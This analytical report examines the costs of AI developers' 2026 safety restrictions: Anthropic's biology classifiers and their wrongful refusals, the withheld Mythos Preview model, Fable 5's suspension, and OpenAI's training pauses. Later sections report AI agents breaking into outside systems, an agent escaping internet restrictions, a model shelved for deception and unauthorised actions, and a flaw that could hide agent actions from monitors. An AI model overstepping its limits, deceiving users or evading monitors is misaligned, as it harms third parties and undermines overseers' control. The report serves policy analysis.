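Both companies exempt some researchers. In 2025 Anthropic offered to lift particular blocks for organisations it already had a relationship with, after checking that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed its usage rules. OpenAI gives selected institutions a less restricted service, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". OpenAI also built a separate model for this work. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind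 for life sciences research* announced it as a research preview in April 2026, and the company opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. American university laboratories can apply for a special plan, but *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says the plan doesn't let them connect the model to their own software.

Exemptions from the filters help large institutions most. OpenAI's special access programme is open only to institutions that have service agreements with the company, and the first version of Anthropic's programme required an existing relationship. A big drug company can easily meet such conditions, but a three-person laboratory with an equally good reason for access may not be able to. Vetting a small laboratory probably takes about as much work as vetting a large one, so a company that wants to help many scientists quickly has a reason to start with the large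 ones.

### What the classifiers wrongly refuse

False refusals are rare when averaged over all users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), the study behind Anthropic's filters, found that the classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05 percent on real traffic, and the company put the extra computing at about 1 percent.

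These averages conceal large differences between users. Sharma and colleagues also ran the classifiers on harmless chemistry questions from two standard tests. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the questions from MMLU, which are at school and college level, but 26 percent of those from GPQA, which experts wrote for graduate students. If one conversation in 200 is about chemistry at that level, blocking 26 percent of those conversations adds only 0.13 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, which a company watching the average could easily overlook.

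Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally produced fewer wrongful refusals while giving the same protection. They concluded that the classifiers had refused expert questions mainly because they could not interpret the questions well enough. If so, better classifiers can reduce these refusals without making the model more dangerous.

A later comparison also suggests that strict models need not refuse so much harmless work. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how models responded to biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83 percent of the toxins and 38 percent of the harmless sequences, compared with 76 percent and 7 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. The difference on toxins could be due to chance, but the difference on harmless sequences is too large for that. A biologist using Sonnet 5 for this task would have met more than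 five times as many needless refusals as one using Opus 4.8.

Even a perfect classifier would block some valuable research, because the same experiment can help develop a cure or a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A classifier that blocks toxicology would stop a chemist working on a similar drug, and Anthropic would not count that as a false positive. Published false-positive rates therefore understate how much legitimate research the filters block.

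### Claude Fable 5 and the older model behind it

The clearest measure of how much biology safeguards limit researchers comes from June 2026, when Anthropic released one new model in two forms. It gave a small group of vetted partners Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, and released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers that passed most biology and chemistry requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its pre-release tests, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers do not trigger and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do. The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on life-science tests therefore approximates how much capability biologists using Fable 5 lost to the safeguards.

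| Life-science test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from patents | 79.8 | 68.8 | 11.0 |
| Working out a molecule's function from its structure | 87.2 | 79.0 | 8.2 |
| Finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols | 66.7 | 59.6 | 7.1 |
| Analysing raw data, on problems human experts had not solved | 46.1 | 40.0 | 6.1 |
| Predicting how mutations affect a protein | 44.8 | 39.6 | 5.2 |
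| Organic chemistry | 90.1 | 86.2 | 3.9 |
| Analysing raw data, on problems human experts had solved | 83.9 | 80.4 | 3.5 |
| Analysing gene activity in single cells | 59.3 | 58.2 | 1.1 |

Opus 4.8 scored at least 86 percent as high as Mythos 5 on every test in the table, so a biologist with a short question probably lost little by using Opus 4.8 instead. The loss may have been larger on long projects, since Anthropic says Mythos 5's lead grows with the length and complexity of the task. Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80 percent of the time. The comparisons were blind, but the scientists work for the company that sells the model.

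Anthropic made the blocks broader than it thought ideal so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. It estimated that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the release "by weeks or months". Biologists would have used Opus 4.8 during a delay anyway, so the early release left them no worse off on biology questions, and everyone else gained. But it weakened the incentive to finish the safeguards quickly, because only biology customers were still waiting once Fable 5 was on sale.

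The biology safeguards on Fable 5 held up some users for longer than others. In early data, fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved a switch to the older model. But the blocks also caught people asking about symptoms or laboratory results, until an update in August cut biology-related switches by about 85 percent. Anthropic said then that Fable 5 was still unusable for professional biology and drug development. On 27 August, eleven weeks after the launch, Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme for life scientists that it was setting up with the US government. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted life scientists could apply to use the latest Mythos model.

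The loss also shrank as the alternatives improved. In July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which replaced Opus 4.8 as the model that answers Fable 5's blocked biology questions. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* noted that Opus 5 answers biology questions itself because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field. By November, the public Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent on a broad test of scientific research, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. The blocks therefore lowered the score by less than a point, but the test covers many sciences, so it is a poor measure of the blocks' effect on a virologist's work.

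The system also causes problems that do not appear in test scores. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check attached files and search results as well as the user's own words, so a research paper in an attachment can trigger a block. Anthropic charges customers for some biology requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, which is meant to discourage coordinated attacks. It also keeps data from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, which may be a problem for a company with secret drug candidates. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* described how outside testers had to search log files to find out which model had answered a question.

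### The danger the blocks are meant to reduce

The best experiment on whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory found no clear effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use AI models. Four of those 77 completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without AI.

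The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but each difference could have been due to chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, or it might have more than doubled it. So few people in either group finished that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The trial is still much stronger evidence than earlier hands-on studies, which had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

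This result is mainly relevant to the filters of 2025, which were meant to stop people with basic scientific training. It suggests that the models of that time gave novices less practical help than their scores on written tests implied. It is much weaker evidence about Fable 5. Anthropic broadened the blocks in 2026 partly because it worried about well-resourced attackers, including states with weapons programmes, and a trial of novices using models from mid-2025 can't show how much a newer model helps a team of experts.

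Anthropic's evidence about experts comes from smaller exercises. In one, six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI.

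If Mythos 5 can replace scarce expertise for someone protecting a rice crop, it may do so for an attacker as well. But the exercise had only six teams, and none worked without the model or with Opus 4.8 for comparison, so it does not show how much Mythos 5 added to what biologists already had. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace most leading specialists but could probably help a well-resourced team develop a new weapon, and said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

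If removing the blocks raised the risk of biological weapons by a tenth, the expected losses would be about $330 million a month, as in the earlier example based on Anthropic's high estimate. Drug companies worldwide spend roughly $300 billion a year on research, or $25 billion a month. By this rough calculation, the benefit of removing the blocks would match the expected losses if Mythos 5 made this research 1.3 percent more productive than Opus 4.8 did. That is a small gain, but it would have to be ten times larger for a weapon that did ten times the damage.

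The blocks are easier to defend once a vetted access programme works well. Suppose such a programme adds little risk and reaches the laboratories that do 80 percent of the research. Removing the blocks for everyone else would then benefit only the remaining $5 billion of research a month, and the model would have to make that research 6.6 percent more productive to justify the same risk. The blocks were therefore hardest to defend in the eleven weeks before Anthropic's programme had enrolled anyone.

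### How much of a delay reaches patients

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lost his father to a disease a few years before a cure arrived, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. Few families know, as his does, what they lost to a few years' delay. But releasing an AI model a month earlier would not necessarily bring a cure forward by a month.

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei discussed what limits how much AI can speed up biology. Even a very intelligent system has to wait for cells to grow and animals to age. It may lack data that only new experiments can supply, some things are too complex to predict, and laws and habits slow people down. He still expected powerful AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, partly because it could get around some of these limits over time. He thought clinical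 trials are slow largely because most drugs work only a little, so a much more effective drug could get through trials faster.

COVID-19 vaccines illustrate both points. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it on 18 December. Faster design could have saved at most two days of those eleven months. But eleven months is very fast for a vaccine, and the trial produced a clear result quickly because the vaccine worked so well and the disease was so common.

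Wong, Siah and Lo (2019) found in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* that the three phases of clinical trials had median durations of 1.6, 2.9 and 3.8 years, or more than eight years in total if a drug goes through them in turn. Only about 14 percent of the drugs that entered trials won approval. Anthropic concedes in *Claude accelerates protein design* that speeding up drug development often has more to do with "policy and operational bottlenecks" than with better science.

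Delaying a model need not delay even the design stage by the same amount, because scientists keep working with the models they have. If the new model would let them work k times as fast as the old one, and it arrives d months late, they lose

d × (1 − 1/k) months,

as long as they have at least d months of design work left when the delay begins. The formula subtracts the work they manage to do with the old model in the meantime.

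| Speed of work with the new model, relative to the old one | Days lost if the new model arrives 90 days late |
|---|---|
| 1.05 times | 4 |
| 1.5 times | 30 |
| 2 times | 45 |
| 10 times | 81 |

Anthropic says its protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, which would put them in the last row. But it doesn't say how much of that speedup Opus 4.8 could have provided. The company's scores for the two models suggest that many tasks belong nearer the top of the table.

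Suppose the result is a drug that will save 1,000 lives a month once doctors can prescribe it. Losing four days at the design stage would lead to about 140 deaths, and losing 81 days to about 2,700. If the drug has only a 14 percent chance of passing its trials, the expected deaths are about 20 and 370. The figure of 3,000 deaths in the earlier example of a three-month delay was based on the assumption that the model would save 1,000 people a month from the day of its release. A model that helps chemists design drugs will not do that, though one that doctors use to treat patients might.

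Even these figures may be too high. If a finished design has to wait two months for a place in a laboratory's schedule, finishing it a month later may make no difference. A drug that starts trials in 2026 may not reach patients until the mid-2030s, and by then later models might have helped find a better one.

How far withholding a model sets research back also depends on whether someone else would have made the discovery. In September 2026 Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, withholding Claude would have delayed the last part of a discovery that was well under way. It would have set research back much further if Claude supplied an idea the group would not have had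 for years. Anthropic also reported that another laboratory had independently corroborated a hypothesis from Mythos 5 about how an *E. coli* protein works. This is good evidence that the hypothesis was right, but it also means that scientists would have learned much the same thing without the model.

In some cases, releasing a model a month late makes patients wait at least a month longer. During an epidemic, researchers and regulators set other work aside, so there is no queue to absorb the delay, and the number of infections may double in the meantime. A team that misses the start of the flu season may have to wait a year to test its vaccine. If a developer's whole series of models slips by a month, every project that depends on them starts late, whereas withholding a single model matters only until a comparable one is available.

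Delay also affects patients more directly when a model helps with the last steps before treatment, such as recruiting volunteers for a trial, preparing an application to regulators or advising a doctor. Since the August update, Fable 5 has blocked much less everyday medical work. It still blocks molecular design and virology at the start of drug development, where a scientist who loses a month still has years of testing ahead before a drug reaches patients.

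## Claude Mythos Preview, withheld from the public in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a finished model that it would not sell to the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

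Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic called the arrangement Project Glasswing and intended it to let defenders fix their software before other developers released models with the same skills. It promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

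### A decision outside the framework

Anthropic's safety framework did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. In a footnote to the model's system card, Anthropic writes that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The company had put off setting a threshold for cyberattacks. It concluded that the model had not crossed its thresholds for automated AI research or novel biological weapons, and that the risk from such weapons would stay low even if everyone could use the model. It withheld the model mainly because of a separate judgment about hacking.

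Anthropic's thresholds did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview, the year's best-known withheld deployment, so loosening them would not have made the model public any sooner. Supporters of thresholds cannot claim the episode as a success either, since a company that did only what the framework required could have sold the model.

Anthropic withheld the model at its own discretion, which comes with fewer duties to explain. It said it would release models of this class to the public once it had better safeguards against misuse, but it did not say how good those safeguards had to be or set a deadline.

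### Why defenders need a head start

Anthropic faced a risk-risk tradeoff within cybersecurity, because the model's skills help both attackers and defenders. Giving defenders the model first makes sense because their job takes longer. An attacker has to find a flaw and exploit it, while a defender has to find it, confirm that it is real, report it to the software's maintainers, wait for a patch and then get users to install it. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. By convention, researchers then wait about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to update. A flaw that a partner reported on the first day would go through both steps in about 59 days, just within the nine weeks that passed before Anthropic released a comparable model to the public, and flaws reported later had less time.

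Defenders mostly need to find flaws, while criminals need attacks that work. Claude Opus 4.6, which was already public, had found many flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did this far more reliably in a simplified version of the same task. A model that looked for flaws but refused to build attacks would still give defenders much of the benefit, although a skilled criminal could use its findings to build attacks.

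By October, anyone could use Anthropic's public models, with restrictions switched on, to find and fix flaws in their own code, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026).

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Defenders found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. Anthropic reported on 22 May, in the first update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Several partners were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

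Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went more slowly. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 62 percent as serious, which implied about 3,900 in total. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or about 2 percent of the serious flaws Anthropic expected to confirm.

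Anthropic pointed out that most maintainers had not had the usual 90 days to respond and that some fix flaws without announcing it. It also conceded that it was adding work to an already overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

Other counts cover different things, which explains much of the argument about whether the project worked. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relays Anthropic's May total for open-source flaws of every severity. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, then followed Anthropic's public records. His *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) covers the records as they stood in September, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) covers November. The October figures come mainly from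 Anthropic's survey of its partners.

| Date | What the count covers | Flaws | Fixed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 97 | Coopersmith |
| September | All possible flaws from Anthropic's open-source scans | 26,153 | 202 or 421, depending on which Anthropic record one uses | Garrity |
| October | Flaws found by 33 organisations and by Anthropic's own scans | About 135,000 | More than 9,300 patches | Punto Informatico |
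| November | All possible flaws from Anthropic's open-source scans | 37,966 | 217 | VulnCheck |

VulnCheck called the November figures a "staggering failure", and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Glasswing had produced 217 fixes. But those figures cover Anthropic's own scans of open-source projects and leave out the flaws that partners fixed in their own software. Mozilla alone had fixed more than 217 flaws by May.

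The October survey gives a better overall picture, though Anthropic and its partners supplied the numbers. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that more than 33,000 of the flaws were serious. If each of the 9,300 patches had fixed a different serious flaw, defenders would have fixed 28 percent of the serious ones. The true share is probably lower, because some patches must have fixed minor flaws. Anthropic thought the full number of flaws was at least five times higher, because so few partners had answered.

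### Whether the danger was marketing

Garrity wondered from the start whether Glasswing was an overhyped marketing campaign, because Anthropic had published so little evidence. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it weird that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. Anthropic also had money at stake. HaystackID's newsletter noted that the company expanded Glasswing in June, one day after filing confidentially to go public.

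Some of the evidence supports the sceptics. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws, rated six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. Those reports came from a scanner Anthropic launched in October, which leaves the checking to maintainers, so they are weak evidence about the findings that reviewers had checked first. Anthropic acknowledged in *About this dashboard* (2026) that many of the findings it had reported duplicated its own earlier ones.

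Anthropic defended its secrecy well by arguing that publishing details before users had installed a patch would expose the flaws to attackers. It said reporting was slow because people have to check each finding, which takes longer than any other step. The model's ability was real, even if Anthropic overstated how serious many individual flaws were. Outside the company, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks.

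VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that Anthropic had discovered. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number exploited would be just as low if the head start had worked, because defenders would have patched most of the flaws before attackers could use them. The same ambiguity made it hard to judge the GPT-2 decision in 2019.

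Other developers took about half a year to catch up. In mid-October an unreleased OpenAI model found about 2,300 possible flaws in Linux, and OpenAI's system reproduced 1,700 of them, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Six months is long enough to patch a lot of software, but patches protect users only once they are installed. Linux developers fixed one severe flaw that Anthropic had reported in mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major suppliers of Linux, still listed their versions as vulnerable.

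### Organisations without access

All eleven launch partners were American. On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that the first group had included too few organisations from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose the new members because, for most of them, a successful attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also estimated in the post that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools of this kind. It had offered them to about 200 organisations, at most one in a thousand of those in need.

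Organizations without access to Mythos Preview did not all lose the same amount. A small business that relies on Firefox and Linux is safer when Glasswing's partners repair them. A company that writes its own billing software gets no such help, and with access it could have started repairing its code at once, without waiting for volunteers.

Many companies were ready to do this. Anthropic sells a tool called Claude Security that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. In its first three weeks, customers used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by then. Companies outside Glasswing therefore had a useful substitute, but they also had engineers who could have used a better model, so they lost something when it was restricted. Overworked volunteer maintainers had less use for it,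 because finding more flaws wouldn't give them more time to fix them.

Unequal access can also distort competition. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners, sell security products. Their smaller rivals had to compete without the model, so Anthropic's choice of partners may have helped the large companies keep their lead.

Security professionals without access to Mythos Preview could still apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for versions of its public models with fewer blocks. The Hacker News (2026) compared the program to a similar one at OpenAI. On 6 October, 26 weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic opened its latest Mythos model to applicants from this wider group. Independent researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for the most restricted of three tiers. The least restricted tier is for testing systems such as power grids, and CNA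 reported that Anthropic vets each member of that tier together with the US government. A foreign electricity company that wants this access therefore depends on US officials as well as Anthropic.

### The cost of nine weeks

On 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. Mythos Preview itself never went on general sale. Fable 5 passed risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, so the public still had no access to Mythos-level hacking skills, and defenders kept some of their advantage.

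A week before the launch, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It solved the problem largely by blocking many more harmless requests than it had with earlier models. In the month before the launch, it also doubled the number of staff working on cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams. Anthropic's employees had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, so the company could probably have moved those staff sooner and shortened the delay, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

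Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as substantially better than its predecessors at software engineering, office work and research, so ordinary users lost something by waiting. But by early June the public had Opus 4.8, and OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would have been without AI, but that estimate doesn't measure its advantage over older models. If it let a programmer work 10 percent faster than the best alternative did, the work done during the nine weeks without it would have taken about six fewer days. If it let them work 50 percent faster, the same work would have taken three fewer weeks.

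Comparing this loss with the danger requires some guesswork. Anthropic suggests that cybercrime might cost the world $500 billion a year, or about $87 billion every nine weeks. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimate that American users gain $97 billion a year from generative AI, or about $17 billion every nine weeks. If an unrestricted release would have increased cybercrime by 1 percent and made generative AI 5 percent more valuable to its users, the extra crime and the delay would each have cost a little under $0.9 billion.

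Nobody knows either percentage. The comparison also leaves out possible benefits of an earlier release to businesses and to users in other countries, and the possible harm of a successful attack on a power grid. A single such attack could decide the result. The value of the delay also depends on the patches and safeguards that Anthropic and its partners produced during those weeks.

Many people might not have had the model in April even without a security problem. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes Anthropic's original plan to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions to a shortage of computing capacity. He thinks competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol forced the company to keep the model in its more expensive plans from 20 July. Subscribers on cheaper plans still had to pay for it by usage. If Anthropic was also short of capacity in the spring, withholding Mythos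 Preview for nine weeks deprived the public of less than it otherwise would have.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, three days after Fable 5's release. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an account of the dispute, no government had previously forced a developer to suspend general access to a model.

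The government issued the order because researchers at Amazon had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no specific reasons and that the report described only minor, previously known flaws. It argued that no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect, and that requiring this of everyone would stop nearly all new releases. According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a consulting firm, members of Congress from both parties asked for the legal basis of the order, and researchers signed open letters calling for the models' return.

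The government evidently thought Anthropic had been too permissive, while many customers thought it had been too strict. The best evidence on this question comes from Anthropic's own tests, though the company had an obvious interest in the result. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including several older and weaker ones. If that is right, Fable 5 added almost no risk in the cases the Amazon researchers had found, and suspending it did little to make anyone safer.

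The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June, but foreign partners had to wait. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. The suspension still affected users after it ended, because the new classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests. Users soon complained that the model had become worse.

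The reports on this episode don't support much of a conclusion about what people lose when they cannot use a model. On the evening of the shutdown, the programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. He eventually received an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8 (Willison, 2026). Most customers could switch to Opus 4.8 too, and few can have come to depend on Fable 5 after three days. The open letters and complaints show that people were annoyed, but not how much work went undone.

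Anthropic and its partners may have better data. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, but customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer. The companies could compare how much work similar customers in the two groups finished during those extra days. If the two groups had worked at the same pace before the suspension, the difference would be a small but direct measure of the work lost to the delay.

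## OpenAI's training pauses and its shelved model in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI twice paused work on models it was still training. It also cancelled a model shortly before its planned release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Fable 5, by contrast, were already finished when they were held back. OpenAI said several times that its decisions were expensive, but it never estimated what its users lost as a result.

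### What OpenAI stopped, and when

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It then stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release.

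On 7 August, OpenAI said that its next flagship model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its Preparedness Framework required. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) made the two-week pause public on 18 August, apparently after the pause had ended. The largest planned training run was still on hold, with no end date. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, confirmed on 1 September that Astra had crossed the threshold, and began releasing the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, a limited set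 of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

The second pause began after 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Under the terms quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then attack its own systems to look for others before resuming. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that OpenAI resumed on 1 October, after what the company counted as an 11-day pause.

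During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI said it had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to take unauthorised actions, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

| Step | Date in 2026 | Trigger | What OpenAI said about the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week halt to some training | July–August | Incident | "Great cost and delays to frontier research" |
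| Slower development of Astra | From 7 August | Written threshold | The same statement covers this step |
| Hold on the largest training run | Until 28 August | Judgment, after the incident and the threshold warning | The same statement covers this step |
| Limits on Astra's cybersecurity abilities | From 3 September | Written threshold | Legitimate work may be interrupted |
| Second pause | 20 September–1 October | Incident | "A real competitive cost to OpenAI" |
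| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | 28 September | Judgment | There is a "trade-off" |

The written threshold accounts for only two of the six steps. If OpenAI had scrapped its thresholds in June, it would probably still have paused after each incident and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for honesty, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done.

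In September, OpenAI described the summer pause as acting on a broader commitment to slow or stop whenever going ahead would pose "an unacceptable safety risk". This commitment lets the company respond to dangers its thresholds did not anticipate. But it also leaves the company to decide what is unacceptable, and does not mention what users lose when it does so.

### What OpenAI did with the time

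OpenAI used the summer pause to separate risky experiments from the internet and from one another, and to extend its monitoring to more of its training. If the new monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

These repairs were incomplete, since an agent reached the internet again within weeks. The 11 days in September seem to have been more productive. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and get online. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data, so finding it also helped people outside the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that a pilot review earlier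 in the year by METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

Some of the summer delay may have been avoidable. Based on tests it ran after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI believes the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented it. If so, OpenAI could have avoided the attack and the pause that followed by protecting its research systems equally well.

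The new monitoring also requires computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20 percent of the amount being monitored. If monitoring covered half the computing OpenAI uses to develop models, and the company couldn't buy more, it would reduce the work OpenAI can do in a year by about 9 percent, or nearly five weeks' worth. In this hypothetical case, monitoring would take up more development time each year than the two-week pause did, though it wouldn't usually be called a delay.

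The investigation was cheap by comparison. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cited outside experts who thought OpenAI had spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the attack.

### Anthropic's halt the same summer

Anthropic at first seemed to take the opposite course. In mid-August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) concluded that the two companies were diverging and might release models on different schedules.

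But Anthropic had stopped some training too. Its models had also broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. On 31 August, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. OpenAI's pause was shorter but seems to have been broader, since it covered reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release.

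Under its policy, Anthropic commits to delay only for models that can automate AI research, so the policy probably did not require this halt. At both companies, then, training stopped because of an incident rather than a capability threshold. The halts also overlapped, so it is hard to argue that either company's pause gave the other a clear advantage.

### What two weeks of progress amount to

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into one scale of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The leading score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates the recent trend at 15 points a year, and a September 2026 update estimates it at 14.

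If a pause pushes back every later model by the same number of days, the best score available on any later date falls by

(points gained per year) × (days of delay) / 365.

| Delay | Points lost at 14 a year | Points lost at 16 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days (the second pause) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 14 days (the summer pause) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 27 days (from the warning about Astra to its release) | 1.0 | 1.2 |
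| 45 days (from the discovery in July to Astra's release) | 1.7 | 2.0 |

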